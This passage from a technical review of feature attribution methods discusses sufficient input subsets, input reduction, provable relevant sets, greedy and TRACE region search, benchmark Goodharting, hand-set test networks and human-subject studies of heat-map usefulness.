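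The subsets also seem to depend on quirks of individual networks. Given only the 5% of pixels selected with one ResNet18, that network classified 94.8% of images correctly, but a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights got 25.8% of the same images right. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns in CIFAR-10 can support a correct classification, and that each network learns its own. The search may also have found combinations of pixels that happen to push one network over the threshold, as adversarial artifacts do.

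The subsets' locations are also unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the pixels in ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image, but only because the search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels in a fixed order. Adding tiny random noise to break the ties moved the clusters towards the centre. The gradient version also produced subsets near the edges on CIFAR-10, but the original search did not. The group interprets a similar pattern on ImageNet as a sign that Inception-v3 relies heavily on backgrounds, but they found it with the gradient version, which may have caused part of it. They correctly reply that every subset reaches the threshold, whichever search found it, but this shows only that the subset is sufficient, not which parts of the image the network usually uses.

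Some evidence connects the subsets to the networks' behaviour on complete images. Misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, and lower confidence would normally make the subsets larger. The networks may therefore make some errors by relying on very little evidence.

The experiments show that the subsets are sufficient when the other pixels have the average colour, but not that the network uses those pixels when it is given the whole photograph. Deleting them from the photograph would not settle this, because the network could use other evidence instead. A more informative test would paste a ship's sufficient pixels into a complete photograph of a dog and compare the rise in the ship score with the effect of pasting random pixels from the same ship.

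### Training changes that enlarge the subsets

Since people recognized images better when they saw more pixels, the group treated larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation. They tested two changes, both of which enlarged the subsets. The first was ensembling, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. It also raised accuracy (from 95.2% to 96.1% for five ResNet18 networks). The second was input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. For ResNet18, it lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary images but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with noise, blur and other distortions.

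Ensembles would need larger subsets even if every member still relied on meaningless specks, because the same pixels have to produce a confident prediction from several networks at once. The improvement on distorted images is better evidence than subset size, at least for dropout, that the network learned something more robust. Training a network to withstand adversarial changes did not prevent overinterpretation in the group's examples.

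Overconfidence explains part of the effect. The group also recalibrated the networks so that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. For ResNet18, the average subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, still far too little for a person to recognize. For VGG16, it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 images still reached 99% confidence, down from 9,048.

### Input reduction for text

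Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had found similar behaviour in language models. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They estimate a word's importance by multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding, which needs one backward pass instead of a separate trial for each word.

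To find even shorter inputs, they added beam search, which follows several paths at once. At each step it considers removing each of up to five of the least important words, not only the least important one. This reduces the risk that one early removal leaves the search stuck, as happened with "not bad good".

They tested the method on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI. On average, 2.3 words remained for SQuAD and VQA, and 1.5 for SNLI.

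One SQuAD question asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers scored 31.7 on SQuAD with the shortened questions and 80.6 with the originals. On VQA, shortening the questions lowered their accuracy from 76.1% to 40.6%. When workers chose between a reduced question and one with randomly deleted words, they were almost evenly split.

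These reduced inputs are sufficient only together with the paragraph or image that Feng and colleagues left unchanged. If a model still answers correctly when the question is reduced to "did", the paragraph may have only one likely answer whatever the question. In that case, the experiment shows how little the model used the question, but not that "did" is evidence for the answer.

Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence. Training never teaches a model to lower its confidence on an input that supports no answer. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the search removed "Broncos" first. A person could no longer tell which of two teams the question was about, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

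To fix this, they fine-tuned each model to be uncertain about reduced inputs while still answering the original ones correctly. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. The average length of the reduced SQuAD questions grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's score on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. For example, a question previously reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect, so the improvement came from the inputs the search had found.

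Unlike the CIFAR-10 subsets, the reduced sentences transferred to a different architecture. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI sentences to a second model, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Known flaws in SNLI probably explain this, since a model can often guess the label from the second sentence alone. Patterns that several models share are more likely to come from the dataset than from the quirks of one network.

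### Subsets with a proof

An SIS is sufficient for one replacement, the average input. Exact methods ask whether a subset determines the output whatever the other elements are, or at least for most of their possible values. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set $S$ of binary inputs $\delta$-relevant for a classifier $\Phi$ if

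$$P_y\bigl(\Phi(y) = \Phi(x) \mid y_S = x_S\bigr) \ge \delta$$

Here $y$ is an input that agrees with the original $x$ on $S$ and is random elsewhere. This is the same idea as the distortion Macdonald and colleagues use for their masks. For these classifiers, a set is $\delta$-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most $(1-\delta)/2$.

One of their small circuits outputs 1 if the first two inputs are both 1 or the third is 0. Suppose all three inputs are 1, so the output is 1.

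| Inputs held fixed | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| First | 0.75 |
| First and third | 0.5 |
| First and second | 1 |

Fixing the first two inputs guarantees the output. Fixing the first and third makes the output less probable than fixing the first alone, because the third input's value is evidence against that output. A search method therefore can't rely on the probability rising as more of the input is kept.

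Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of a given size exists is NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete for $0.5 \le \delta < 1$. The problem is hard because there are too many subsets to check (784 cells have about $10^{236}$ subsets) and because checking one subset exactly means counting over all possible values of the remaining inputs.

Sampling can largely remove the second difficulty if wrong answers are acceptable for sets very close to the threshold. The first difficulty remains, and it is the reason for the limit that Macdonald and colleagues reported for masks. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set close in size to the smallest one. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021) is the journal publication of these results.

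Exact answers are still possible for restricted kinds of classifier. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) study classifiers that can be converted, using other researchers' methods, into Boolean circuits that make the same decisions. On suitable circuits, they can compute the reasons behind a decision and check whether it depends on a protected feature, such as a person's sex. They also show that the reasons for one unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier makes biased decisions on other inputs. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) relaxes the definition of a relevant set so that an algorithm can find subset-minimal sets for decision trees in polynomial time. A set is subset-minimal if no smaller set within it qualifies, though a different qualifying set may be smaller.

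For photographs, a proof over all completions mainly covers unrealistic images, because most random settings of the missing pixels look like noise. The subset needed to guarantee the prediction on these images may be much larger than the one needed on natural photographs.

### Searching over image regions

Grouping pixels into regions makes discrete search feasible without gradients. The Oregon State group searched for sufficient groups of cells on a grid of only 49 cells and drew the results as Structured Attention Graphs. Most recent methods divide the image into a few dozen irregular regions and start from an empty set. At each step, a greedy search tries every remaining region and adds the one that raises the score most. Ranking all the regions this way takes 2,080 evaluations when there are 64 of them.

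This approach works well if the score is submodular, which means that a region adds less when more of the image is already present:

$$F(S \cup \{u\}) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(T \cup \{u\}) - F(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T$$

If the score also never falls when regions are added, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the greatest possible gain for the same number of regions. The simplest version of the two-Pomeranian example, with one patch per dog and a score of 1 whenever either dog is visible, meets both conditions, since the first dog raises the score to 1 and the second adds nothing. The dogsled photograph does not meet both, because the dog and the sled raise the score only when they are visible together. If a patch of snow raises the score by 0.05 on its own, greedy search adds the snow first.

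Backward selection handles the dogsled correctly because removing either the dog or the sled from the complete image sharply lowers the score. Carter and colleagues (2019) chose backward selection for this reason and called submodularity an inappropriate assumption for trained models.

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the greedy approach to LIMA (Chen and colleagues, 2024) and credit it with strong insertion scores. They object that the best set of eight regions may not be the first eight in a greedy ranking, because each step looks only one region ahead. They propose two ways to choose a better starting set.

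The first, CoPAIR, merges the regions into a few larger groups and scores each group, then scores every pair of the best groups. Testing pairs directly would find the dog and the sled if each falls mostly within one group. But a group can also include background, so CoPAIR's result is not a minimal explanation.

The second, TRACE, looks for a set of exactly $k$ regions:

1. Give every region the same weight.
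2. Draw a batch of random masks that each keep $k$ regions, favouring regions with higher weights.
3. Run the model on each masked image and record the score.
4. Raise the weights of regions that appear often in the best masks, and lower the others.
5. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and report the best mask seen.

There are about 4.4 billion ways to keep 8 of 64 regions, and TRACE tests only a small sample of them. Gu and colleagues analyse how the updates make good masks more likely, but they say the result is not a certified optimum.

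TRACE was applied to errors by models that answer questions about images. RePOPE, a relabelled version of the POPE benchmark, asks whether a named object is in a picture, and models sometimes say yes when it isn't. A single mask from TRACE corrected the answer in 94.4% of these cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.0% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. These results show that a small edit can usually reverse the error. They are weaker evidence about what caused it, because the search looks for masks that change the score and a yes-or-no question has only one other answer.

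### Discrete search compared with gradient masks

| Method | Typical computation | Needs gradients | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 300 forward and backward passes | Yes | Values from 0 to 1 | None on size |
| Extremal perturbation | 9,600 forward and backward passes | Yes | Nearly on-or-off | None on size |
| SIS, 784 elements | 307,720 forward passes per subset | No | On-or-off | No single element can be dropped |
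| Batched Gradient SIS | About 900 forward and backward passes | Yes | On-or-off | Reaches the threshold |
| Greedy search, 64 regions | 2,080 forward passes | No | Ranking | Near the best only if the score is submodular |
| TRACE | Set by the user | No | On-or-off | Best of the masks tried |

Gradient masks work better when the input has many elements, because one backward pass gives information about all of them. Discrete search suits short texts, small images and models for which users can see only the outputs. Its on-or-off masks are also easier to interpret, because the score is for exactly the input the reader sees, with no partly faded content.

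A search that doesn't use gradients can still produce artifacts. The original SIS search computes no gradients, yet it found the 25-pixel subsets on CIFAR-10. The freedom to choose individual pixels is enough to produce them, so the smoothness constraints used on gradient masks, or the use of whole regions, also matter for discrete search.

A user can also combine the two approaches by rounding a finished gradient mask to on-or-off values and then testing whether each kept cell can be dropped. For an extremal mask that keeps 10% of a 32 by 32 grid, one round of these tests takes about 102 forward passes. If no cell can be dropped, the mask has the same guarantee as an SIS, and if some can, the smooth outline includes unnecessary cells.

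## What independent tests found

Optimized masks have had mixed results in comparisons by other groups and in tests with known answers. These results are better evidence than those from the researchers who introduce a mask method, who usually choose the tests and tune the settings themselves.

### Why removal metrics favour masks

For an image with $d$ pixels, the insertion metric is the average score over all the steps:

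$$\mathrm{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(m_k)\bigr)$$

where $m_k$ is the on-or-off mask that keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels. A preservation search for a mask of fixed size maximizes one term of this sum, as long as it fills the gaps the way the metric does. Singh and Namboodiri's schedule of 20 masks maximizes something close to the whole sum. A high insertion score for such masks mainly shows that the optimizer worked, and the same is true of deletion masks and the deletion metric.

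Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use the metric as the training loss. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of any image. At each step it picks a random $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and adjusts the ranking to raise the score. They compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, and came first on three networks and fifth on VGG16.

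They argue that if people accept these curves as a measure of faithfulness, optimizing them directly is the principled choice. That is reasonable, but the curves are then no longer an independent check on the method. Ra-NEM's lead also depends on how the test replaces removed pixels. On ConvNeXt, it beat RISE by 0.199 when the test set those pixels to zero, but by only 0.063 when the test blurred them.

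The older mask methods in the comparison had no such lead. IBA averaged 0.455, though only over the three convolutional networks. A smooth mask limited to 10% of the image, much like an extremal perturbation, averaged 0.386, below RISE (0.422). This mask is at a disadvantage because the metric depends on a ranking, and a nearly on-or-off mask leaves much of the order arbitrary. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the comparison.

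The problem also affects methods that don't use masks. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method that sets each feature to zero and records the change in probability should, in theory, get the best possible deletion and insertion scores. But this holds only when features act separately, unlike the two Pomeranians.

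*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) relates the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score may track explanation quality for the methods researchers first tested it on, but not for methods they later design to raise it.

A model's developer can raise the scores too. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly inflated a language model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. They exploited differences in how the selected words, the leftover words and complete texts look. For example, a model that recognizes leftover words could give its original prediction a low probability when it sees only those words, which would raise the comprehensiveness score as if the selected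 words had mattered.

### A network with hand-set weights

A better test needs a correct answer that does not come from removing pixels. One approach is to design a dataset in which only certain features determine the label, but a trained network may not use all of those features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when it saw only the edge objects. When it saw only the central objects, it was right half the time. A map that highlighted the central object would match what the designers intended but misdescribe how the network classified the images.

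Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it names the most common colour among patches on a uniform background. Its first layers detect exact colours:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr)$$

Each $I$ is 1 if that colour channel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise. Three matching channels give $3-2=1$, and two give 0. Later layers count the detected pixels, so every pixel in a patch matters equally. Pixels of the target colour raise that colour's softmax probability, and pixels of the other patch colours lower it.

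The test graded each map by precision and recall, weighting each pixel by its value in the map. A method passed if its $F_1$ score, which combines the two, was at least 0.5. Extremal perturbations, IBA and Grad-CAM mark only supporting evidence, so for these methods the test counted only pixels of the target colour. It also graded these three against a smoothed version of the correct answer.

All three methods passed. IBA was the most faithful. Extremal perturbations had high recall but low precision, because the masks also covered pixels that did not support the class. Fixing the mask's area could cause the low precision. If the target colour fills 4% of the image and the mask has to keep 10%, its precision is at most about 0.4, but its $F_1$ score can still reach 0.57, which is enough to pass. Zhang and colleagues say that passing does not establish that a method is faithful, because the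 test can only rule methods out.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and the sliding occluder, failed when they used black as the reference colour and passed when they used the exact background colour, a very dark grey with a value of 20 in each channel. People would hardly notice the difference between the two colours.

The researchers also used the network to test the removal metrics. They added channels that respond to any unexpected colour and feed into the counting layers at random, which imitates a trained network's erratic reaction to unfamiliar images. They then ranked the attribution methods by each metric and by the known answer. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means complete agreement. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the change in score matches their importance in the map.

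| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unexpected colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts erratically to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

With the erratic reaction, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the correct ranking. Even without it, insertion agreed only moderately with the correct ranking. The researchers chose the strength of the reaction, so the exact figures may not carry over to a network like ResNet-50. The tests also cover only convolutional and fully connected networks, not transformers.

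### Patches designed for a trained network

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) designed an input for an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. They started with an image of random noise and optimized the pixels of a small patch until the network responded to it as a chosen class. They moved the patch during optimization so that the result would not depend on its location.

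Further loss terms control how a patch affects other classes. To make patch $B$ activate class $b$ but have no influence on class $a$, which has its own patch $A$, they minimized

$$L_b + \bigl(f_a(A,B) - f_a(A)\bigr)^2 + \bigl(f_a(B) - f_a(\varnothing)\bigr)^2$$

The first term is low when the network detects class $b$ in patch $B$. The other two terms penalize any change that $B$ causes in the score of class $a$, with and without patch $A$ in the image.

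They built four tests this way:

- **Irrelevant patch.** The image contains $A$ and $B$, and the measure is the share of the map for class $a$ that falls on $B$.
- **Two classes.** The image contains one patch for each class, and the measure is how much the maps for the two classes overlap on the patches.
- **Single patch.** Only $A$ is present, and the map for class $b$ should not highlight it. The measure is the correlation, across images, between how strongly the two maps highlight the patch.
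- **Redundant patches.** Either of two patches is enough for the class, and the measure is the correlation between the importance of the two.

Lower is better in the first three tests, and higher is better in the last.

| Method | Irrelevant patch | Two classes | Single patch | Redundant patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
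| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |

Extremal perturbations were the best of nine methods on the first two tests but failed the single-patch test. When the researchers asked for an explanation of class $b$, the mask still tended to select patch $A$, which contributes nothing to that class. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that removal methods may settle on the only predictive pattern in the image, even if it predicts another class. A mask with a fixed area also has to select something, and the rest of the image is noise. The test's design guarantees that patch $A$ is neutral only when it is fully present or replaced by noise, but the mask search also uses blurred and half-faded versions.

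Extremal perturbations had the worst score on redundant patches, because the preservation objective needs only one of the two patches. The score exaggerates the failure, though, because it is a correlation between the two patches' attributions and does not measure how one-sided the masks are. If a map's total is fixed, splitting it 45 to 55 on one image and 55 to 45 on the next gives a correlation of −1, the same as choosing only one patch each time. The published examples do show masks leaning towards one patch, so the diagnosis is probably right.

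Guided backpropagation scored best on redundant patches, but it also put 70% of its importance on the irrelevant patch. Its high score seems to come from highlighting whatever is in the image. Khakzar and colleagues warn that a good result on redundant patches means little for a method that fails the other tests.

They also moved IBA's bottleneck through the four blocks of a ResNet. The irrelevant patch received 0.211 of the importance when the bottleneck was in the last block, 0.315 when it was in the first, and 0.311 when it was in the second, where Schulz and colleagues placed it in ResNet-50. Placing the bottleneck earlier gives a finer map, but these maps gave more importance to the irrelevant patch. All these figures come from patches on noise, which look nothing like photographs, so they are better evidence of how the methods behave in principle than of how often they fail in practice.

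### Tests with people

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a classifier. They recruited 320 people online and showed each one photographs with ResNet-34's predicted label and its confidence. Participants had to decide whether the label was correct. Half saw photographs from ImageNet and half from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

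Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, or none. The first group saw a Grad-CAM map, and the second saw an extremal perturbation map, built in the same way as for the pointing game. The third saw a map from a salient-object detector, which finds the most prominent object without using information from the classifier. The fourth saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label, and the fifth saw no explanation. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

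| Explanation | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly from one another. On the dog images, participants shown extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than those shown no explanation.

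The mix of images affects these numbers. For each dataset, the images were 150 that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, 150 that it had misclassified, and 150 adversarial images that it had also misclassified. If participants saw the three kinds equally often, someone who rejected every label would be right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on the dogs. Participants with explanations, except those with salient-object maps, tended to accept the label more often, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong.

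Nguyen and colleagues also recalculated accuracy for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, automatically accepting labels above a fixed confidence threshold was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.79%, and those who also saw heat maps reached up to 88.77%. On the dog images, the threshold alone reached 81.14%, and people shown heat maps or no explanation did worse. People shown similar training images reached 82.88%, although they had been among the worst on the mixed set. The researchers suggest that few participants knew enough about dog breeds to correct the classifier.

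They also tested whether automatic scores predict usefulness. For 150 correctly classified images per dataset, they compared people's accuracy on each image with the map's score in the pointing game and on two measures of overlap with a human-drawn box. For extremal perturbations, the correlations were negligible on both datasets. For Grad-CAM, they were 0.15 to 0.22 on ImageNet and negligible on the dogs. This is good evidence that a better-placed map does not help people much on a given image. They did not test removal metrics such as insertion, or whether methods with better average scores help people more.

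In a smaller test, five machine-learning researchers given Grad-CAM maps were right 68.00% of the time, and six others given similar training images were right 76.67% of the time. The groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and none of the researchers saw an optimized mask.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 crowd workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options. Some workers also saw five maps: extremal perturbations at 20%, 40% and 50% of the image, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.81 without the maps and 0.73 with them. In the second, which used the same 200 images in both conditions and separate groups of workers, accuracy was 0.73 without the maps and 0.63 with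 them.

The drop was largest when the wrong class looked similar to the right one (0.84 to 0.66) and when the classifier seemed to rely on the background (0.59 to 0.41), for example by labelling a bathroom "shower curtain". The other four options were random classes, so workers could often find the answer by picking the one that resembled the photograph. The maps may have distracted them from this. Because workers saw all five maps together, the experiment cannot show whether the extremal masks helped or harmed.

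Research on heat maps in general is similarly mixed. The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) includes one study in which maps helped people notice that a model relied on spurious correlations, but only under some conditions. In another study, maps did not help people predict a model's answers and sometimes made their predictions worse.

### Three qualities that can come apart

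Tests of explanations measure agreement with labelled objects, faithfulness to the network or usefulness to a person, and success on one does not imply success on another. Nguyen and colleagues tested maps from a salient-object detector, which is trained to mark objects as people do, and such maps tend to score well on the pointing game. They cannot be faithful to ResNet-34, because they would be the same for any classifier. Yet on ImageNet people did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM or extremal perturbations, so neither a good pointing score nor a helpful map is evidence of faithfulness.

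Carter and colleagues found sparse pixel subsets on CIFAR-10 that accurately describe how the network responds to the edited images, but people could rarely recognize a photograph from so few pixels.

Extremal perturbations did well on some tests of faithfulness and badly on others. They left out irrelevant patches better than any other method Khakzar and colleagues tested, but still highlighted the wrong class's patch when it was the only one present. They also lowered people's accuracy on dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heat maps often highlight a large part of the dog without showing the feature that distinguishes the breed, so a map can mark the dog's location correctly and still leave the user unable to judge the label.

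Similar training images were the most useful explanation on ImageNet, although they do not show which pixels the classifier used. *HIVE* (2021), a study of how people use visual explanations, found almost no correlation between how well a heat map located the object and how confident people were in the prediction. Usefulness also depends on the task. A researcher who wants to know whether a chest X-ray classifier relies on a printed character needs a faithful map, even if it looks strange. A hospital that plans to show such maps to doctors also has to test whether they improve the doctors' decisions.
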